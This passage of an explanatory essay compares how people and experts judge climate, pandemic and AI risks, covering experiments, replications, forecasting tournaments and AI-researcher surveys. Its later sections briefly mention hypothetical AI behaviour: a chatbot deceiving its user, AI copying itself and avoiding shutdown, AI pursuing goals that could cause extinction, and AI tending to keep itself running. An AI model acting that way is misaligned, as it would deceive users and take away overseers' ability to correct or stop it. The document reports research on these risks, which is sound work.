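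Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined this research in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on description is robust, though its size depends on the choice. Small samples were the largest cause. But the difference remained when people saw outcomes in nearly the true proportions, so people must also weigh what they have seen differently from what they have read.

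Catastrophes are rare enough that even a lifetime is a small sample. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a fifty-year-old has a 61% chance of never having lived through one. Fifty years without a disaster would have less than a 5% chance of occurring only if the yearly risk were above about 6%, so they are strong evidence only against risks that high. By the same standard, the four years since ChatGPT appeared exclude only yearly risks above about 53%. Even that assumes the risk stayed constant, which is doubtful when the systems keep changing. The record can't provide reassurance about extinction, because anyone who consults it has necessarily survived.

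People who use chatbots every day without serious harm are like participants in the card experiments who have drawn hundreds of harmless cards. They may also have read a few alarming warnings. One could predict from the experiments that they would give the danger too little weight if they rely on their own use, or too much if they rely on a stated probability. No experiment appears to have tested which happens with AI. A poll comparing users with nonusers wouldn't settle it, because people who distrust AI probably use it less.

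### Experience of the virus and of extreme weather

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to compare people who happened to experience a danger with those who didn't. Early in the pandemic, Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues did this with 6,991 people in ten countries, in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world* (2020). Across the combined sample, people who had personal experience of the virus saw it as a greater risk. The relationship was also statistically significant in more than half of the countries separately. Perceived risk was also associated with people's values, trust, and hearing about the virus from friends and family.

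The pattern fits the idea that experience makes a danger feel real, and it appeared in several countries, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But people with more exposed jobs were more likely to catch the virus and also had good reason to rate the risk higher.

Instead of learning from experience, people may assume that misfortune happens to others. Kuper-Smith and colleagues surveyed people in Britain, Germany and the United States early in the pandemic and found that, on average, they thought they were less likely than other people to become infected.

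Psychologists call this optimism about personal risk, though some of it can be accurate. If five hospital workers in a town of 100 people each have a 50% chance of infection and the other 95 people each have a 2% chance, the average risk is 4.4%. Those 95 people are right to say that their risk is below average. A survey can identify bias in a whole sample if the sample represents the population, but it can't show which individuals are wrong.

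This optimism matters less for the worst outcomes of AI. A person can think she is less likely than her neighbor to lose her job to a machine or fall for an AI scam. But she can't expect to be safer than others in a catastrophe that kills everyone, so she can feel safe only if she doubts that it will happen.

Climate change gives people more time to learn from experience, but they seem to learn little. Howe, Marlon and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019). They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events on opinion. The studies measured weather and opinion in so many ways that the results are hard to compare.

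Nobody experiences a climate directly; people feel a hot week and then decide what it means. A 2014 study described in Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* found that when people explained a warm winter, their politics and existing beliefs about global warming had more influence than the actual temperatures on whether they blamed climate change. A survey in Florida also found that many residents failed to notice a five-year rise in temperature, and that their sense of risk depended more on their beliefs and party than on how much warmer it had become.

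Of the 46% of Americans who say they have personally experienced global warming, some believe in it because of the weather they have had, and others attribute the weather to it because they already believed in it. Existing beliefs would probably also shape how people interpret an AI accident. If a chatbot deceived its user, one person would see an early sign of lost control and another would see a faulty product.

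### Getting used to slow change

People might also fail to notice a trend because their idea of normal moves with it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues, 2019) looked for this in US Twitter posts about the weather. The study compared how much people remarked on a temperature with how unusual it was for that place and time of year, and estimated which past years people used as their standard. People based their idea of normal weather on only the previous two to eight years, according to Kerlin (2019), who reported the study for the University of California, Davis.

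A moving standard can hide a great deal of warming. Suppose a town warms by 0.04°C a year. Measured against the temperature at the start, it is 2°C warmer after fifty years. Now suppose residents compare each year with the average of the eight years before it. Those years lie 4.5 years back on average, so the difference they notice is

0.04 × 4.5 = 0.18°C

The gap between current temperatures and a moving baseline stays at 0.18°C however long the warming lasts, and ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides it. Using climate model projections, Moore and colleagues found that temperatures would hardly stand out from such a baseline at any time this century, despite large absolute increases.

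They also checked the general mood of the posts. Unusual heat and cold still made people unhappier after they had stopped mentioning the weather, so they had not got used to living with it.

Popular Science reports that the researchers did not test whether this changes what people think about climate change. The study measures attention to weather, and many Americans worry about the climate even though few often hear the subject mentioned. Someone can consider this July normal compared with last July and still know from the news that both were hot by historical standards. The estimate of two to eight years comes from one country and one website, and needs independent replication with other data.

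### Yes-or-no data

Presenting gradual change differently might make it harder to overlook. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers paired each temperature graph with a freezing graph that had an equally strong trend.

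People who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures (*d* = 0.40). The people who saw the freezing record also thought the temperature had changed more, though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The effect was slightly larger with records from five real lakes (*d* = 0.49).

Liu and her colleagues think yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In another experiment, 73% of those who saw the freezing record thought the pattern clearly changed at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact higher. A statistical model built to find break points as well as possible made the same mistake, so the illusion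 may come from the data as much as from the people reading them.

Emotion explains part of the effect. When the trend was weak, labeling the same data as "froze" or "did not freeze" made the impact seem larger than labeling them as below or above 29°F. When the trend was clear, the labels made little difference.

The team repeated the main result several times, including once with a trend line added to the temperature graph to make the rise obvious. This makes the result more credible than most single findings in this area, although the team ran all the replications itself. The researchers measured how large the change seemed to people, but not whether people worried more or did anything about it. People who saw a larger impact were also not necessarily more accurate, since part of the difference came from perceiving a break that doesn't exist.

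News about AI often reports yes-or-no results, such as a model passing an exam that earlier models failed or proving a previously unproved theorem. If the lake result carries over, such news would make progress seem larger and more sudden than a curve of rising test scores would. But people might also get used to each new ability within a few years, as they do to warmer winters. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility. Researchers could adapt the lake experiment by showing one group a model family's scores over time and another group only whether each of those models passed.

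## Whether knowledge and expertise correct misjudgment of climate and pandemic risk

Many of the errors described so far come from difficulty with numbers or a lack of knowledge. If these errors explain why people take climate change or a pandemic too lightly, people who know more science and reason better with numbers should worry more about both, and experts should judge these risks most accurately.

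### Science literacy and division over the climate

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

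Concern fell very slightly as science literacy and numeracy rose (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, respectively). Even numeracy, which had the stronger correlation, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern.

Values mattered far more. People who favored social hierarchy and disliked collective interference with individuals rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values rated it at 7.4. People with more scientific and numerical ability were slightly more concerned in the egalitarian group (0.08) and slightly less concerned in the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among their most capable members. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

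The gap between the groups widened only modestly with ability. If the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 3 points, moving from one standard deviation below average ability to one above would raise concern by about 0.5 points in the egalitarian group (2 × 0.08 × 3) and lower it by about 0.7 in the hierarchical group. The gap would widen by about 1.2 points, compared with an average gap of more than 4.

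Kahan and colleagues explain the division with cultural cognition, the theory that people form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their group. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate might lose friends at work, but his opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. He therefore has a personal reason to agree with his coworkers, and if he is good with evidence, he can find better arguments for their view.

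A survey can't establish that this is what happens. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side's leaders think. The quiz covered physics and biology, so learning about the climate in particular might still raise concern. The researchers also cautioned that their results don't rule out other obstacles, including the weak feelings that remote dangers produce.

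### The skin cream and the gun ban

To find out whether people use their numerical skill selectively, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some of them read about a fictional trial of a skin cream and saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
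| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to work. Far more of its users got better than got worse, and more users than nonusers got better. But the trial had more than twice as many users as nonusers, so the right comparison is between proportions:

with the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75% got better

without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84% got better

People who used the cream were less likely to improve. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped.

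The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns now counted cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. Again there were two versions. In one, the ban was associated with less crime, as Democrats would tend to expect, and in the other with more.

Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, about 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did. People with low numeracy scores were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and people with high scores were 45 points more likely.

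Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. On their account, a numerate person accepts the first-glance answer if she likes it, but if she dislikes it, she does the division and discovers the mistake. A less numerate person is more likely to miss the mistake either way.

The theory depends on the 20-point gap between 45 and 25, but the experiment measured that gap imprecisely. The margin of error was 16 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 to 36 points.

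### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Most later studies have not found the effect. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Ballarini and Sloman, found that politics biased people's answers, but did not find that it biased numerate people more. *Failure of failure to replicate* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2018) included Kahan's objection that it was unfair to call this a failed replication, and his claim that Ballarini and Sloman had privately admitted this to him. Kahan and Peters argued that testing the effect properly requires a large sample that represents ordinary Americans.

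*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) was another attempt to reproduce the original finding. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that replication, report in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021) that it did not do so. Others have called its results mixed.

The best test so far directly addresses Kahan's objection. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) recruited 2,355 people from a panel representing the US population, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was representative enough. They applied the original study's numbers to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

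Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them just as much when the answer didn't suit them (*P* = 0.94 for the difference). For gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half showed less bias, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by independent teams to replicate the effect, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The successful one was Australian and concerned climate change, so the effect might occur on some topics and not others. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* offers little support for this idea. It found that people judged fictional climate studies in line with their attitudes. Numerate people were better at telling the studies' outcomes apart, but the data were inconclusive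 about whether numeracy changed people's bias toward their own side.

These failures weaken the explanation that able people use their skills to protect their group's beliefs, but they don't undermine the 2012 survey's finding that people with more scientific and numerical ability were more divided.

### Reasoning from different starting points

Two people can also disagree about the same evidence without protecting anything. In the standard account of rational belief, a person updates like this:

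odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

Suppose a study's results are four times as likely if gun bans raise crime as if they lower it. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 that bans raise crime now thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone who began at 4 to 1 is now at 16 to 1, or about 94% sure that bans raise crime. They still disagree, even though both gave the study the same weight.

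That can't fully explain the answers in these experiments, because the question was what the table showed, and a person's earlier opinion about guns shouldn't affect that. But it can affect how carefully she checks. A shopper who expects to pay $40 will look over a bill for $90 and probably won't look over one for $41. This habit will make her miss errors that fit her expectations, even though it has nothing to do with group loyalty.

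Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found results that fit this reading in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In October 2020 they gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version, although they disagreed sharply about the pandemic. Yet on a nonpolitical question, 86% of participants said the table showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, whether or not it did, seemingly because they already believed it.

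In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) repeated the skin cream and gun experiment with 1,000 Americans. They found motivated numeracy when they grouped people by their earlier opinion about whether gun control reduces crime, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Drawing the proportions as shaded lines instead of printing a table made answers 75% more accurate, whatever people's politics.

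Kahan replies that identity also shapes people's earlier beliefs, so an effect of those beliefs may be an indirect effect of identity. Stagnaro and colleagues measured both. After they accounted for participants' earlier beliefs about the policy, participants were still 8.1 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, and another 6.1 points more accurate when it matched their earlier beliefs. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though a single survey question is a rough measure of belief.

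Skill with numbers, then, probably does not make people more biased. But little evidence suggests that general scientific knowledge makes Americans more worried about the climate, as it should if ignorance were the main cause of low concern. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become signs of group membership, and that on the rest, such as whether antibiotics work, people of all abilities mostly accept the evidence.

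### Whether climate scientists understate the danger

Climate scientists know the evidence far better than the public does, but some researchers think scientists describe it too mildly. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists have under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in the physical science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Their examples include the possible breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They suggest the cause is professional norms such as restraint, skepticism, dispassion and moderation.

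A norm of caution can make a report understate a risk even if every scientist's private judgment is accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a glaciologist's estimate that there is an 80% chance an ice sheet will shrink quickly, but she reports only claims of which she is 95% sure. Her report will leave out the rapid loss, and a reader who takes it as her best guess will expect too little sea-level rise.

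In 2007, the IPCC projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The range left out possible rapid changes in how ice flows into the sea, because scientists could not yet model them well. That year the climate scientist James Hansen accused ice sheet researchers of "scientific reticence".

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, is not convinced by either paper and argues that their examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. A scientist may omit a process because she can't calculate it, not because it sounds alarming. The effect on the reader is the same, but she could fix it by describing the missing process in words beside the number, which would not take more courage. RealClimate also points out that the charge of reticence gives people an excuse to ignore any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday scenario.

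Selected cases are also weak evidence of a bias toward mildness, because even unbiased projections sometimes miss. If scientists give unbiased ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, about 5% of outcomes should fall above the ranges and 5% below. To show a bias, researchers would have to collect all the projections of a given kind and find many more misses on the dangerous side than on the mild side. Brysse and her colleagues describe several plausible examples. These are enough to make the idea worth testing, but they don't show how common the problem is.

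In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more relative to how likely it was, along with the ways it might lead to famine, war or the collapse of societies. Critics replied that many climate studies already assumed emissions so high that they were no longer plausible. Both sides may be right, because a study can assume extreme emissions and then examine only wheat yields, which reveals little about whether a government would survive losing those harvests. Scientists could continue to neglect the worst outcomes in their research even if each of them, when asked, gave those outcomes a sensible probability.

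### Forecasts of the first year of COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers ask experts and the public the same questions and later check their answers. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modelers, with some clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

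| What people predicted | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |

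Experts were more accurate on all four questions. Their advantage was greatest on the number of infections, where the typical expert was off by a factor of about 3 and the typical member of the public by about 26. They also judged more accurately how deadly the virus was, perhaps because they had seen early published estimates. The gap was smallest on the number of deaths, where the typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical member of the public by 3.8. Experts' estimates of deaths were not statistically significantly better than those of the most numerate quarter of the public, who were off by a factor of 3.3.

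The public expected far too few infections, but also thought the virus killed several times the actual share of the people it infected, so complacency alone doesn't explain these mistakes. A person with those beliefs might be terrified of catching the virus and still see little need to close schools.

The ranges test calibration, meaning whether people are right as often as they expect to be. A well-calibrated person's ranges would capture three of the four outcomes on average. Experts' ranges captured 1.8, those of the numerate quarter of the public 0.7, and those of the public as a whole 0.5. All the groups were overconfident, but the experts were much less so.

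Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and did not reward accurate answers with money, so the results may not apply to the scientists who formally advised the government. Participants also gave a single best guess before their range, and that order tends to make ranges too narrow. Three of the outcomes are estimates, because nobody counted every infection.

Other surveys from those months found similar errors. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, healthcare workers forecast the pandemic better than other people but still underestimated it. In Germany that month, the public's median forecast of deaths for the whole year proved too low within 16 days.

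### The preparedness rankings of 2019

Experts had also judged in advance which countries could best handle an outbreak. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on capacities such as disease surveillance and laboratory testing, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 110 people per 100,000 in both countries and fewer than one per 100,000 in New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th.

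Part of the mismatch comes from comparing countries' reported deaths without adjustment. Countries with older populations lose more people to the same virus, and countries with good laboratories count more of their dead. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and uncounted deaths in 2023, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. New Zealand is also an island country that closed its border early. But the index measured countries' capacities, and much of what happened in 2020 depended on when leaders chose to use them, so a government that treated its high rank as a forecast would have been badly misled.

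### Whether distance explains the experts' errors

Experts' forecasts of COVID-19 do not seem to have improved as the catastrophe came closer, as they should have if experts underestimated it because it seemed remote and abstract. McAndrew and Reich describe surveys of American disease modelers in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, and Recchia and colleagues report how some of the forecasts turned out. In mid-March 2020, 18 modelers predicted how many US cases health authorities would have reported by March 29, less than two weeks away. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, but the true number was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible. The same group's range for deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did include the eventual 379,705.

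In late March, the threat was immediate for people who studied epidemics for a living. Case counts were rising fast, partly because testing was expanding, and even a small error in the estimated growth rate leads to a large error in the forecast case count within days.

Distance should also push errors in one direction, by making people underestimate danger. Overconfidence should only make their ranges too narrow, so the true value could fall above or below them. The 2014 Ebola outbreak helps to separate the two explanations. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts, in which only 37% came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Of seven forecasts that described a best case, four predicted more deaths than occurred. Experts were too optimistic about COVID-19, too pessimistic about Ebola, and overconfident about both.

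Overconfidence is therefore the better explanation for the pandemic forecasts, while professional caution or the limits of models better explain the mildness of some climate reports. Neither conclusion is certain, because none of these studies measured how distant or abstract the danger felt to the experts. The forecasts also cover only two outbreaks, which is very little evidence because people forecasting the same epidemic can all be wrong for the same reason.

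Training and feedback can reduce overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who learn each day whether yesterday's forecast was right, are well calibrated, and so were the best teams in a long-running US government tournament on world events. A group of practiced amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus seems to have beaten disease modelers on several questions about COVID-19. People who forecast human extinction, including those in recent tournaments on the subject, can't learn this way, because no one would be alive to check their forecasts if it happened.

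## What AI experts estimate and why they disagree

The typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at about 5%. Most want society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but very few name extinction when asked what worries them most. Experts, like the public on climate change, can therefore look alarmed or complacent depending on the question. Since nobody knows the true risk, a low estimate doesn't show that an expert is discounting it.

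### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey to ask for probabilities, which is now three years old. In October 2023, the researchers emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Nearly all participants answered the last question in this table, and each was also randomly given one of the other three.

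| What researchers estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that this happens within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that it happens because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI better than humans at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

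The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those surveyed put the chance at 10% or more.

The third answer doesn't fit with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It looks like the error Yudkowsky warned about, in which an added detail makes a story seem more probable. The medians exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the next one after 5% is usually 10%.

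In the same survey, 70% of researchers thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. A majority (54%) called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want, very important or one of the most important problems in the field. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same forecasters. The institute says the panel has over 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey round from May and June 2026 that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within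 five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was 10%.

An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely she considers each scenario. If she gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance and slow progress the rest, her estimate is

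0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the century's total risk of such a catastrophe to AI. Experts also considered smaller AI disasters more likely than the public did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

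### How the question and the sample change the answer

AI researchers appear much less worried about existential risk when asked an open question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam, a member of the team, analyzed 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

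Including everyone who named a related concern without mentioning extinction (alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety or human disempowerment) would raise the total to 12% at most. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with the end of the world, which is a fair description of what they pay attention to. But the 3% doesn't contradict the median of 5%. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation because she sees it every day.

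Asking directly about extinction may instead push answers toward greater concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates concern.

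AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it words questions in several ways, reports how much the wording affects the answers, and compared the demographics of people who did and didn't respond. The invitations also described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting worried researchers in particular. These precautions are sensible, but demographic data can't show whether the people who declined were less worried than respondents of the same age and nationality.

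Wording can matter far more than it did in this survey. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. The examples may have taught people how to express very small probabilities, or they may have made small numbers seem like the expected answer. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training with numbers might protect them from an effect that large.

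Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that asked people attending a talk about the risk nearly the same question as the first one in the table. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such a talk are presumably more worried than most.

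We can't tell from any of these surveys whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%, but they show that most AI researchers don't dismiss it when asked for a number.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Skilled forecasters who don't specialize in AI give much lower estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people took part from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and argued in teams, and were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasion.

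The median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%. Months of discussion changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading one another.

The stalemate may have arisen partly because some participants didn't put in much effort or didn't understand the other side. A large tournament covering many topics was poorly suited to testing these explanations, so the institute organized a smaller study on AI alone.

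### Where the disagreement comes from

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study. The concerned participants were all domain experts referred by people at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and in the effective altruism community, so they do not represent AI experts in general. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

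Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and tried to find the causes of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to something outside the debate, the growing attention that policymakers and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

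The two sides did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, we can split each side's estimate into two factors:

chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe given powerful AI

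Dividing the final medians by these figures puts the second factor at roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics, so the two groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

The participants disagreed on four points about that period: how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

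More general habits of thought lay behind these differences. The skeptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out others, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both observations are historically accurate, but neither side could show that its own was the better guide to AI.

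The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

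A numerical example from the study shows why the gap would remain so wide. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if not, she lowers it to 0.4%. The sign would more than triple her estimate, but she would still be far below someone who started at 25%.

The two sides largely agreed about the longer term. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the skeptics didn't consider AI harmless, even though their estimate for this century was low.

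These skeptics still wanted governments to act on the danger, though someone who knew only their estimates might not realize it. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

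| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The domain experts did better on all four. But all four successes have the same cause, which is that language models progressed faster than most people expected, so they are not independent.

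*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the full set of questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For instance, they expected hydrogen to be cheaper, and more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, than turned out to be the case. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

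The tournament's most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the tournament gives no good reason to side with either group.

The missed AI forecasts count against anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress. They count less against the skeptics in the later study, because most of them already expected powerful AI this century. A person can be completely wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone. However, faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, and both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought this would raise the risk.

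### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Many AI researchers may worry little about AI risk because they don't know the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people with machine learning experience, mostly authors from a leading conference. Of the 111 who responded, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

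Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation also doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety. Grace and colleagues raised the same problem after finding a similar pattern, in which researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

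Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Participants' views hardly changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the low concern among ordinary AI researchers, but it can't explain why the skeptics in the eight-week study, who knew the arguments well, remained unconvinced.

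The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that experts hold different views of how AI will develop. The eight-week study traced most of the disagreement to such views. Field found that experts' beliefs form two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that may resist control. People who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. The link between these last two beliefs is partly circular, since thinking that AI can always be turned off is a reason to consider the risks overstated, but the pattern suggests that many unconcerned experts have reasons for their view, whether or not those reasons are good.

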